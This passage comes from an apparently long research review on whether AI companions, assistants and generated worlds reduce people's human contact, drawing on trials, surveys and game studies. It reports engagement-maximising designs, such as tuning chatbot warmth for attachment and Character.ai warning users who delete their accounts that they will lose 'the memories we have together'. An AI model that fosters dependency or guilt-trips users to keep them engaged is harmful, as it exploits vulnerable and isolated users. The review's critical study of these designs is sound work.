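The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44 per cent who said goodbye had reported more separation distress than those who left (66 points against 36). But people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, because the goodbye rate was also high at the coldest setting.

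In a parallel study, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye to the chatbot were about half those of people who had talked to it daily for a month. Warm chatbots increased people's interest in future AI companionship after a month of conversations, but a single session had no significant effect. Kirk and colleagues randomized the chatbot's warmth within each study but didn't randomize people between the studies, so the difference in odds could partly reflect who signed up for a month of daily conversations, rather than the effect of repetition.

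They then sorted the participants in the main trial by whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down:

- Both rose for 45%.
- Both fell for 18%.
- Liking rose and wanting fell for 14%.
- Liking fell and wanting rose for 23%, which the paper treats as a sign of dependency forming.

Roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot had the last pattern, "dependency", compared with 21% of those with a cold one, or one more person in every 23. The difference was one more person in every 11 when people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics were compared with those who had a cold one and politics. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the sorting uses only the direction of each trend. Someone who liked the chatbot slightly less and was slightly sadder about the break counts as much as someone whose feelings changed a lot.

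People who intend to keep using a companion, or are sad to lose it, also don't necessarily go back to it. Kirk and colleagues' participants had no chatbot to return to, but Guingrich and Graziano's did. Among those who answered a follow-up four weeks after the payments stopped, 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting, compared with 62% of the word-game players who said they had kept playing. Very few of the students who had texted Sam carried on either. For most people, a few weeks with a companion don't seem to create a strong habit.

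### The most appealing dose

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. A company that optimized for any of them would probably make its chatbot less warm than it could.

Commercial models seem to be moving towards that peak. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at λ = 0.28. These scores rely on one AI model's judgement of others. Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why the scores rose, but they suggest that developers train on people's reactions to single conversations, when warm chatbots have their largest advantage. Chai and Meta trained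 their reward models, described in the previous section, on reactions to single replies. If users' ratings of a first conversation guide training, those ratings will overstate how much users will like the chatbot after a month.

### No measurable benefit to social life

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, and warm chatbots had no measurable effect on either compared with cold ones. For the social score, which combines loneliness with people's reports of their social ties, the margin of error on the effect runs from −0.02 to +0.10 standard deviations, so any harm from relationship-seeking itself was tiny over this period. The researchers did not record hours spent with friends, so they could have missed a small fall in socializing.

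People who spent the month discussing emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about British policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off, and the political group was about 0.09 standard deviations better off. (The confidence interval printed for the last figure, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) Kirk and colleagues cautiously conclude that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

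### How the results fit together

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Effect on loneliness | Effect on social contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 296, 15 minutes | A person, YouTube, nothing | Fell about as much as with a person | – |
| Li and colleagues | 296, two weeks | A stranger, a journal | Same as the journal, worse than the stranger | – |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Word games | None found | None found in self-reports |
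| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Small differences between versions | No clear difference between versions overall |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365, four weeks | Life as usual | Rose | Fell |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Colder versions of the same chatbot | None found (combined with social ties) | None found (combined with loneliness) |

People usually feel better right after talking to a chatbot, as De Freitas and colleagues, Li's team, and Kirk and colleagues all found. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the improvement from a warm chatbot faded over the month. None of the trials lasting two weeks or more found that having a chatbot reduced loneliness compared with not having one.

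Whether a chatbot appears harmful depends on what it is compared with. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with other chatbots, so they could not detect an effect that all the chatbots shared. Guingrich and Graziano used word games, which were a good control, but their sample was too small to detect the sort of effect that Fréget and colleagues could. Their French result is therefore compatible with the others, and it deserves more weight than the null results on whether chatbots reduce time with people.

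Personal topics may be part of the explanation. Fang and colleagues also found slightly more loneliness among people assigned to personal conversations than among those who could talk about anything, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, results were slightly worse for emotional topics than for politics. But in an earlier five-week trial of 149 people, which Guingrich and Graziano summarize, participants encouraged to use chatbots for social and emotional support came to like spending time with other people more as the weeks passed.

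The trials also mostly recruited people who had little need for a companion. About 72% of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used one, and only 4% of Kirk and colleagues' used AI daily for company or emotional support. Elizabeth Dunn, who led the student trial with Li, thinks companions might help more isolated people, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That result is encouraging, but the chatbot may not have caused it. Loneliness also fell slightly among Fang and colleagues' participants, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

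### What a few weeks can't show

Participants in these trials used the AI very little. Fang and colleagues' average participant talked to ChatGPT for about two and a half hours over the month, and Kirk and colleagues' 20 daily conversations add up to between 1.7 and 3.3 hours. Someone who spends an hour a day with a companion exceeds those totals within four days. Five minutes a day can hardly replace an evening with friends, so trials like these barely test whether companions take time away from other activities. They also can't rule out that liking recovers, or that wanting keeps growing, after the fourth week.

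Random assignment is another limitation because it removes self-selection. The people who matter for withdrawal are those who choose a companion and keep using it for years. Most trial participants would have tried a companion once and stopped, but they continue because they are paid.

If one user in 100 eventually became so attached that their social contact fell by two standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is well inside Kirk and colleagues' margin of error and probably too small for even the French trial to detect. Yet 1% of the population would be about half the estimated share of people in Japan who are hikikomori.

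Researchers could try to recruit such people before they become heavy users, but it would be unethical to assign anyone to years of intense use to see whether they withdraw. They can instead study people who already use these products. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI for either one day or two weeks.

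## What happens after a year of use, or when people stop?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by measuring loneliness and chatbot use only once, because each would produce lonely users. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to separate them by surveying the same adults four times over a year.

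Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, and that 979 of them answered all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so most of the sample had no AI companion even in a loose sense.

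### Does loneliness come before chatbot use, or after it?

Researchers call this design cross-lagged. Write L for a person's loneliness, U for their social use of chatbots and t for the survey. In its simplest form, the model is a pair of equations:

L(t+1) = a × L(t) + b × U(t) + other influences

U(t+1) = c × U(t) + d × L(t) + other influences

The coefficients a and c describe how much loneliness and chatbot use persist from one survey to the next. The coefficient b is positive if, among people who are equally lonely in January, those who use chatbots more then tend to be lonelier in May. The coefficient d is positive if, among people who use chatbots equally in January, those who are lonelier then tend to use them more in May. If loneliness drove chatbot use but chatbot use didn't affect loneliness, d would be positive and b close to zero.

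Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. Folk says in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that both effects are small and about the same size.

The effect of chatbot use on loneliness is less certain than the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. It appeared when the researchers measured isolation with a single question, but not when they used a broader, more stable measure of social connection. The reverse effect appeared with both measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is closer to a settled self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change.

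That may be right, but the answer to a single question is also a noisy measure, so the model can't fully adjust for how lonely people already were. Chatbot use can then appear to cause some of the existing loneliness that the question missed. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Some other change in people's lives could also have raised both loneliness and chatbot use. The surveys covered moves, break-ups, new relationships and new children. Break-ups were followed by weaker social connection but not by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. Illness or a falling-out with friends could still explain it.

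Even if both effects are real, they may not produce a spiral, a word Folk advises against. Suppose that a and c are 0.6 and that b and d are 0.05, numbers invented to represent small effects, and that a person becomes one standard deviation lonelier than usual. Four months later, their loneliness is 0.6 above its usual level and their chatbot use is 0.05 above. After another four months, their loneliness is down to 0.3625 above usual, and the chatbot accounts for only 0.0025 of that. Loneliness and chatbot use would keep driving each other up in this example only if a + b exceeded 1.

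Average use in the study also stayed about level over the year, so a large share of users can't have had runaway growth in their use. The effects could still be much stronger for a small group.

### Character.ai users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 American adults who had already chosen to use Character.ai, a companion app where people chat with fictional characters, mentors and romantic partners. The researchers reached 439 of them again about a year later.

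About a quarter of those 439 had quit. People who had used the app more intensely at the start were more likely to still be using it, and the odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation of early intensity. Using it mainly for companionship made no measurable difference to whether they stayed. But among people who had started out equal in companionship and in sharing personal matters, intense early use predicted more of both a year later. Some people seem to start using the app for other reasons and later come to use it as a companion.

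At the second survey, people who used the app more intensely spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), as did people who used it more for companionship (−0.14) or disclosed more to it (−0.15). Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people. This relationship is weak, since intensity accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in time with people.

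Heavier users also had slightly lower well-being. By the researchers' own estimates, less time with people explains between a quarter and a third of this association, which doesn't really support their conclusion that it is the main explanation. Multiplying the link between intensity and in-person time (−0.17) by the link between in-person time and well-being (about 0.14) gives an indirect effect of −0.02. The remaining direct link is larger, at −0.06. It isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

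The study also can't show that chatbots reduced contact. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use. A user who lost touch with friends after moving to a new city might chat more as a result. Folk and Dunn's findings make it quite likely that, for at least some users, having less human contact led to more chatbot use.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. The people who returned had lower well-being than those who didn't and had used Character.ai less intensely at the start. The heaviest users, who matter most for social withdrawal, were therefore among the most likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but acknowledge that the correction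 can't remove bias from things they didn't observe.

### Users with few friends

The same research group had earlier studied 1,131 Character.ai users at a single point in time, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Some people may be in both studies. Intense use at first appeared to go with higher well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People who were proud of using the chatbots, or found it meaningful, did well.

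The pattern reversed among people with few friends or relatives to confide in. Among them, intense use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they had come for companionship. People who told the chatbot more about sensitive subjects also had lower well-being, although confiding in another person is usually associated with higher well-being. Stanford HAI describes a possible vicious circle, in which isolated people turn to a companion and then see even less of others. Data from a single point in time can't show whether this happens, and people in distress already have more sensitive things to disclose.

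Survey results differ on whether isolated users do worst. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Companions may suit some isolated people and not others, or the surveys may have reached different kinds of users. Neither study shows how these people would have fared without a chatbot.

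The American snapshot is more useful for the simpler question of how many people use chatbots as companions. Just under 12% of the Character.ai users gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, yet slightly more than half described them with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among the 244 people who shared their transcripts, more than 80% of the conversations involved seeking emotional or social support. Part of the gap arises because the questionnaire made people choose a single main use, as shown in the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). Any survey that counts companion users by their main reason will probably miss most of them.

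### Two weeks without AI

If chatbots take the place of people, users who give up chatbots should see more of other people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* tested this with the same method researchers had used for Facebook. In Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026), Dora Zhao, the paper's lead author, explains that many earlier experiments had people start using AI. Assistants were so common by 2026 that she wanted to know what sustained use did.

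The team screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users, of whom 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The 625 who took part used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Zhao and her colleagues randomly assigned 306 of them to the two-week break and the other 319 to the one-day break. The one-day break was meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep dropout rates similar in the two groups.

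A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device, though it couldn't detect the use of a different assistant on a phone. Of those who finished the two-week break, 81% kept to it completely.

| Outcome | Effect of the two-week break (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
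| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| People interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

The paper's summary lists time spent socializing among the significant increases, but the average difference between the groups wasn't significant. The gap did widen significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day. Together, the two estimates imply that it grew from about zero at the start to nearly 0.3 by the end. This would be consistent with people needing several days to get back into the habit of seeing others. A longer break might therefore have had a larger effect, or the gap might have levelled off in the third week.

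The estimated fall in loneliness is small and imprecise. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.30, three times what they found, and the published p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.01 to −0.19. They also replaced the main statistical model they had registered, although the registered analysis gave similar results.

Working hours didn't change measurably, so the extra contact doesn't seem to have come at the expense of work. There is also no sign that using AI leads people to work less. The trial doesn't show whether people got less done in those hours without AI.

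### Help that people no longer ask for

Very few of these people used ChatGPT mainly as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and her colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small requests that bring people into contact. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. An assistant could reduce contact this way even if nobody designed it to hold attention.

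When participants described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Another 18.8% described seeking more contact in general, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% reported little or no change. So some people had been using AI instead of asking others for help, but these answers don't establish that as the main reason for the changes in participants' social lives.

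How much time people had spent on AI each day also made no difference to how much their loneliness fell, which counts against the idea that chatbots make people lonely simply by taking up their time. People who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer did benefit more. The researchers think AI may have become a bigger part of their routines, but people who signed up early may also differ in other ways. Although participants mostly used AI for tasks, about four in five had used it socially at some point, so losing those conversations could have contributed to the effect.

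Everyone in the trial knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and they reported their own loneliness and socializing, so those who gave it up may have overstated the benefits because they wanted to believe the effort had done some good. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group (−0.43 standard deviations), but the difference in recorded use was not significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. Those records are noisy and leave out other assistants, so they may have missed a real drop. But people may also have exaggerated how much they had cut down, and if so, they could have exaggerated how much they socialized.

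However, the break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. If participants had just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would probably have reported improvements there too.

Dropout was uneven despite the precautions. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, presumably because they had an $80 bonus to wait for and the others had $5.71. The researchers adjusted for this, and the results held up. (OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no part in the design or analysis.)

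A harder problem is that only just over a third of the people screened were willing to stop for $40 a week, and someone in love with a companion would probably want much more. The experiment is therefore informative about ordinary users but provides little evidence about the most attached, who might gain more from stopping or might find it miserable and go straight back.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence that AI displaces human contact. In the French trial from the previous section, adding a daily personal conversation with AI left people lonelier and reduced their time with friends and family. In this experiment, taking AI away had the opposite effect. Both experiments were randomized, and participants' wish to please the researchers is a less convincing explanation for the two results together than for either alone.

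### People who stop on their own

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report what 16 young adults said about falling in love with an AI companion. They appear to be the same 16 people whose accounts of manipulative companions came up earlier. Seven had broken up with their companion, and five of those seven later went back. In the trials, by contrast, most people lost interest once the payments stopped.

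Some accounts describe displacement directly. One woman would finish studying for the evening, then text her companion until she fell asleep. She gave up video games and stopped joining calls with her friends. Another participant went from chatting for two hours a day to chatting from morning until night. A third said that after talking to her companion, "I feel like I got my socialization for the day", and that she hadn't bothered anybody. Her account fits the earlier suggestion that a companion can displace friends without taking up the whole evening.

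But many of these people were already isolated when they started. The woman who felt she had done her socializing began using Character.ai at university, where she had no family nearby and found it hard to connect with her peers. Two others stopped needing a companion when their circumstances changed. One man began during his exams, when he had nobody to talk to, and lost interest once they were over. Another woman started after a break-up and deleted the app about two months later, by which time she was seeing more of her friends.

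Others stopped but came back. One woman said she couldn't last more than a few days because she had nobody to tell when something good happened, and she compared the experience to taking drugs. A man who had left out of shame returned because he was lonely. Another returned after about a year and thought he would need companions less if he had a partner or a fuller social life. If people start these relationships and return to them because they are lonely, the heaviest long-term users will be lonely even if the companions didn't cause their loneliness.

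Most of the 16 interviewees saw the relationship as good for them overall. They reported less distress, better communication skills and more confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well, but also less interest in looking for a partner. Higher expectations might help someone avoid a bad relationship or stop them from starting a good one, and we can't tell from interviews with people this age which will happen. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities devoted to companion apps, so they probably missed people who tried an app and were indifferent to it.

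### Companions that lead back to people

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs of both more and less involvement with others. They collected Reddit posts by 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", covering the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these people with Reddit users who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and with others who hadn't posted about assistants. To remove trends that affected everyone, they subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences.

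After first posting in a Replika forum, Replika users wrote more about other people, but also more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Either change is difficult to attribute to the chatbot. The researchers used that first post as the starting point, rather than the first conversation with Replika, and whatever prompted someone to join the forum may have changed their writing too.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 15 people who used companions. Some had rehearsed social situations with the chatbot and felt more confident with people as a result, which is a stimulation effect. Others had come to rely on it too much and withdrawn, which is a displacement effect. Researchers once debated these two effects for the internet, and the same app seems able to produce either.

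Rehearsal has some experimental support. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2026 study by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Both groups rated their conversations about the same, so the chatbot's supportive manner didn't seem to make the real conversations worse. But the people who prepared used AI for the single purpose of getting ready to talk to someone else, which is very different from talking to an AI companion every night.

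Posts by enthusiasts are even more positive. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people. Many of the relationships began by accident, while people were using a chatbot for something practical. Members often reported feeling less lonely and benefiting overall. Few reported harm, though some acknowledged that they had become dependent. The most popular posts in a community that exists to support such relationships would be expected to be positive, whether or not companions are good for most people.

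*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a wider set of 248,830 posts from seven communities and inferred signs of behavioural addiction from the text. Romantic companions were associated with strong attachment, but disruption to people's goals and offline relationships appeared more often with companions that acted as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%). The posts don't show how common such disruption is among users in general, and people may seek out a coach because their lives are already in disorder. Still, the posts suggest that studying only AI romance would miss some people whose offline relationships are suffering.

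## Would AI-generated worlds hold people more strongly than today's games?

Nobody has measured how strongly AI-generated worlds hold people, because those open to the public in late 2026 mostly run for a few minutes at a time and few people can use them. Any estimate has to start from how the technology works and how games and role-play chatbots have affected people so far.

### How a world model works

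An ordinary video game keeps a record of its world, so a lamp that a player leaves burning in a cellar is still burning when the player returns a week later. A world model, which generates video frame by frame in response to what the user does, usually has no such record.

Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a recent model in enough detail to write the process down. Each new frame x_t is drawn from

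P(x_t | g, a_t, x_(t−1), …, x_(t−k))

where g is the opening description and first image, a_t is the user's current input (a camera movement, or a written action such as throwing a ball), and the remaining terms are the last k frames. The model starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. That picture joins the stored frames, the oldest frame drops out, and the process repeats. At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds for each one.

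The limited window explains why these worlds change while the player is looking elsewhere. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, draws on up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. A minute is 1,440 frames. If a player lights the lamp, leaves for two minutes and comes back, no frame in the window shows the lamp, and the model will probably generate a different cellar. Earlier systems were much worse. Willison (2024) noted that in Oasis, a 2024 imitation of *Minecraft*, players could lose the whole world just by looking straight up at the sky.

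At least one openly released research model can run for hours without the image breaking down, but a player who returns to a cellar may still find a different one, even if the image is sharp.

Developers have also begun to add a language model that plans events. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, compares this planner's role in Genie 4, Google's newest model, to a film director's. If a stove catches fire, the planner should follow it with smoke, then the sprinklers, then people reacting. A developer could optimize the planner for engagement by having it draft four possible next events and choose the one most likely to keep the player in the world, as Chai's filter did with chatbot replies. Neither Google nor Runway describes doing this.

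### What the public can use in late 2026

Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The table compares it with Genie 3, which Google still offers, and with Runway's model. The table's sources are Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026), and the Runway and Decoder pages.

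| | Genie 4 | Genie 3 | GWM Worlds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | About a minute | Three minutes | No preset limit |
| Consistency | Objects and details drift over time | Uses up to a minute of earlier detail | Long-term memory is imperfect |
| Shared play | Still a research problem | – | Works in a demo |
| Access | AI Ultra subscribers and Google's developer tools | AI Ultra subscribers | Research preview |

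(虎嗅网 cites The Verge for a two-minute limit on Genie 4. Google DeepMind's own page gives around one.)

The newest Google model therefore has shorter sessions than the one before it. Generating longer sessions hasn't been the obstacle for some time, since *Introducing Odyssey-1* (Cameron, 2025) already described coherent streams of five minutes or more. Limited chip capacity is a better explanation. Google capped sessions at 60 seconds when it first gave subscribers access in January 2026. Shlomi Fruchter of DeepMind explained in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator* that each session ties up a chip that nobody else can use, so short sessions let more people in.

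An ordinary game mostly runs on hardware that the player has already bought. Suppose instead that a company pays $2 an hour for the chip that runs a generated world, a figure chosen only for illustration. Someone who played for two hours every evening would cost the company about $120 a month. If the company charged a flat subscription, it would have good reason to want that person to log off. This incentive may not last. Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy (2026), in *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview*, used a small open video model to build a real-time world model designed to need little computing power.

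None of these systems is a mass product. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) describes Google's service as an experimental research prototype, available to adults on the $200 tier of AI Ultra. Since November, subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan have been able to join a waitlist. Runway asks interested people to fill in a form.

### What AI could change about ordinary games

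AI may affect games sooner if developers add it to conventional ones, which keep their own record of the world so that objects don't vanish by mistake. AI could then supply endless new places and quests, characters that remember the player, and difficulty or a story fitted to one person.

The 2016 game *No Man's Sky* offered practically endless content, using algorithms rather than modern AI to generate more than 18 quintillion planets. At launch, over 200,000 people were playing it at once on Steam, the PC games store, but the great majority had left within a month. Many returned over the following years as the developers added more to do. An unlimited supply of places was evidently not enough to keep people playing. AI might do better, because a formula that recombines the same parts quickly becomes repetitive, but there seems to be no published trial of AI-generated content that measures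 how long people keep playing.

There seem to be no such figures for characters with memories either, but companion apps suggest how memory could hold people. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Character.ai warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the memories we have together". A shared history makes it harder to leave, even for someone who no longer enjoys the conversations much. A game character that had followed a player through three years of adventures could have the same effect.

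The best evidence is for fitting a game's difficulty to each player. In a 2017 paper, *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Su Xue and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts modelled a player's progress as a series of attempts at levels, with a chance of quitting after each. Their system set the difficulty of each attempt to maximize the number of rounds the player was expected to play before quitting. In tests on a live puzzle game, this raised engagement by up to 9%, or about five extra minutes a day for someone who plays for an hour. There seems to be no comparable test of a story written around one player. Such a story could matter more, since people follow stories for reasons other than a well-judged challenge.

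### Role-play with chatbots

Text roleplay is the closest thing to a personal generated world that many people already use. On Character.ai and similar apps, users act out adventures, romances and fantasies with characters who answer immediately and go along with almost anything. Text is far cheaper to generate than video, so a session can last all night.

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries describing addictive chatbot use, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They sorted the accounts into three types. Some people were absorbed in a fictional world through escapist role-play, some relied on the chatbot as a companion, and some asked one question after another in pursuit of information. The researchers found the same attraction in all three types, which they call the "AI Genie" because users get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. People described conflict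 with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop, both standard components of behavioural addiction. Several cases involved sexual content.

Shen and colleagues suggest that finding a substitute activity may work better as a treatment for role-players than for other users. This is plausible, because role-players could read or write stories instead, whereas people who use AI as a confidant would need another person. But the evidence is what Reddit users thought had worked for them.

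The study also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction and so found people who believed they were addicted. They describe such cases as relatively rare. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction argue that there is too little evidence of real impairment. Still, the accounts make it fairly clear that a world doesn't need pictures to absorb some of its users, so the technical limits of Genie 4 offer less protection than they seem to.

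### Does immersion make the pull stronger?

If text alone can affect people this much, a character that seems to share the room might affect them more. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports two experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. In the first, 167 students read a scenario about talking to a chatbot that showed either high or low emotional intelligence. Those who read about the more emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological wellbeing but worse social wellbeing, which covers relationships and involvement with other people. Feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both effects.

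The second experiment, with 350 students, added augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real surroundings. Some students read about a text chat, while others watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room. Augmented reality increased both the gain in psychological wellbeing and the drop in the desire to see people offline.

These students only imagined having such a companion, so they could report how appealing it seemed but not how it affected their friendships. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what students expect than of social withdrawal.

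Virtual reality headsets have offered much deeper immersion for a decade, but most people don't own one. In the investment bank Piper Sandler's spring 2023 survey of American teenagers, 29% owned a headset, but only 4% of those owners used it every day. Among people who play on Steam, who should be unusually keen, the share with a headset stayed around 2% through 2025. Headsets are bulky and make some people sick, and light glasses might remove both problems. Still, the immersion headsets already offer has not been enough to make most teenage owners use them daily.

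### What games have done to their players

People have had absorbing video games for decades, so games are the best check on the fear that AI-generated worlds will cause mass social withdrawal. The strongest study of their effect on well-being comes from Japan, where Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 consoles were so scarce during the pandemic that many shops sold them by lottery. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues, 2024) compared people who won the right to buy a console with people who entered and lost. Because the winners were chosen by chance, the comparison avoids self-selection.

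Owning a console reduced psychological distress and improved life satisfaction by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations, depending on the console and the measure. The upper end is a very large effect for a games console. Playing more also improved well-being, but the benefit tapered off beyond about three hours a day. Adolescents gained more than adults from the Switch but less from the PlayStation 5.

The study probably makes consoles look better for people than they normally are, because many other ways to spend an evening were unavailable at the time. It also measured how people felt, not how often they saw their friends. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people play more only because games make them miserable and they can't stop.

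Some players can't control their play, put it ahead of other interests and continue despite the harm. The World Health Organization recognizes this as gaming disorder, typically when it has lasted at least a year. Matthew Stevens and colleagues pooled 53 studies in 2021 and estimated that 3% of people had the disorder, or about 2% in the studies with better samples. Andrew Przybylski and colleagues surveyed adults in four countries and estimated between 0.3% and 1% in 2017. The estimates vary mainly because questionnaires use different thresholds, and many surveys recruit young people or players.

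Even 1% of a large country is many people. But these figures come after developers spent decades making games cheaper, more social and available on every phone, and most players never came close to a disorder. To cause mass social withdrawal, generated worlds would have to affect ordinary players in a way that games haven't.

AI-generated worlds might hold people more strongly than today's games by removing the other players. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2024, 89% of American teenagers who played games played with others, in person or online, and 47% had made a friend online through a game. Google's generated worlds don't currently let people play together, and Google DeepMind lists interaction among several users as an open problem. Runway's demo lets people control different characters, but it sends the same picture to all of them.

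If AI-generated worlds drew players away from shared games, or if AI teammates replaced human ones, people could lose contact with friends without spending more time on screens. Time diaries would miss much of this loss because they don't record online company. It seems a more realistic danger than a world so beautiful that nobody can leave. Developers could largely avoid the loss of contact by designing these worlds for groups.

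### The predicted exodus

This fear is older than generative AI. In *Exodus to the Virtual World*, published in 2007, the economist Edward Castronova predicted that hundreds of millions of people would move much of their time into virtual worlds over the next generation or two because life there would be more fun. He expected that governments would have to make the real world more enjoyable to compete.

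Castronova was close to right about the number of users. *World of Warcraft*, the model for many such predictions, peaked at about 12 million subscribers in 2010 and then shrank, but other worlds replaced it. Roblox, a platform where mostly young people play in worlds that other users build, reported about 112 million daily users in the second quarter of 2025. They spent 27.4 billion hours there that quarter, or about 2.7 hours a day for each daily user, which is as long as the average American watches television.

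Yet two decades of better graphics, faster connections and far larger virtual worlds have so far not caused a mass withdrawal that shows up in the averages. Games and leisure computing still take up only 37 minutes of the average American's day, and even the disputed estimate of the effect on young men's work came to less than an hour a week. Most people who visit virtual worlds do so for part of an evening and still go to school or work. However, Castronova's "generation or two" hasn't passed yet, and heavy use among today's children could carry into adulthood.

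### Would people choose a simulated life?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank believing it was real. He thought most people would refuse, because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as though they are. He used this to argue that pleasure isn't all that matters in life.

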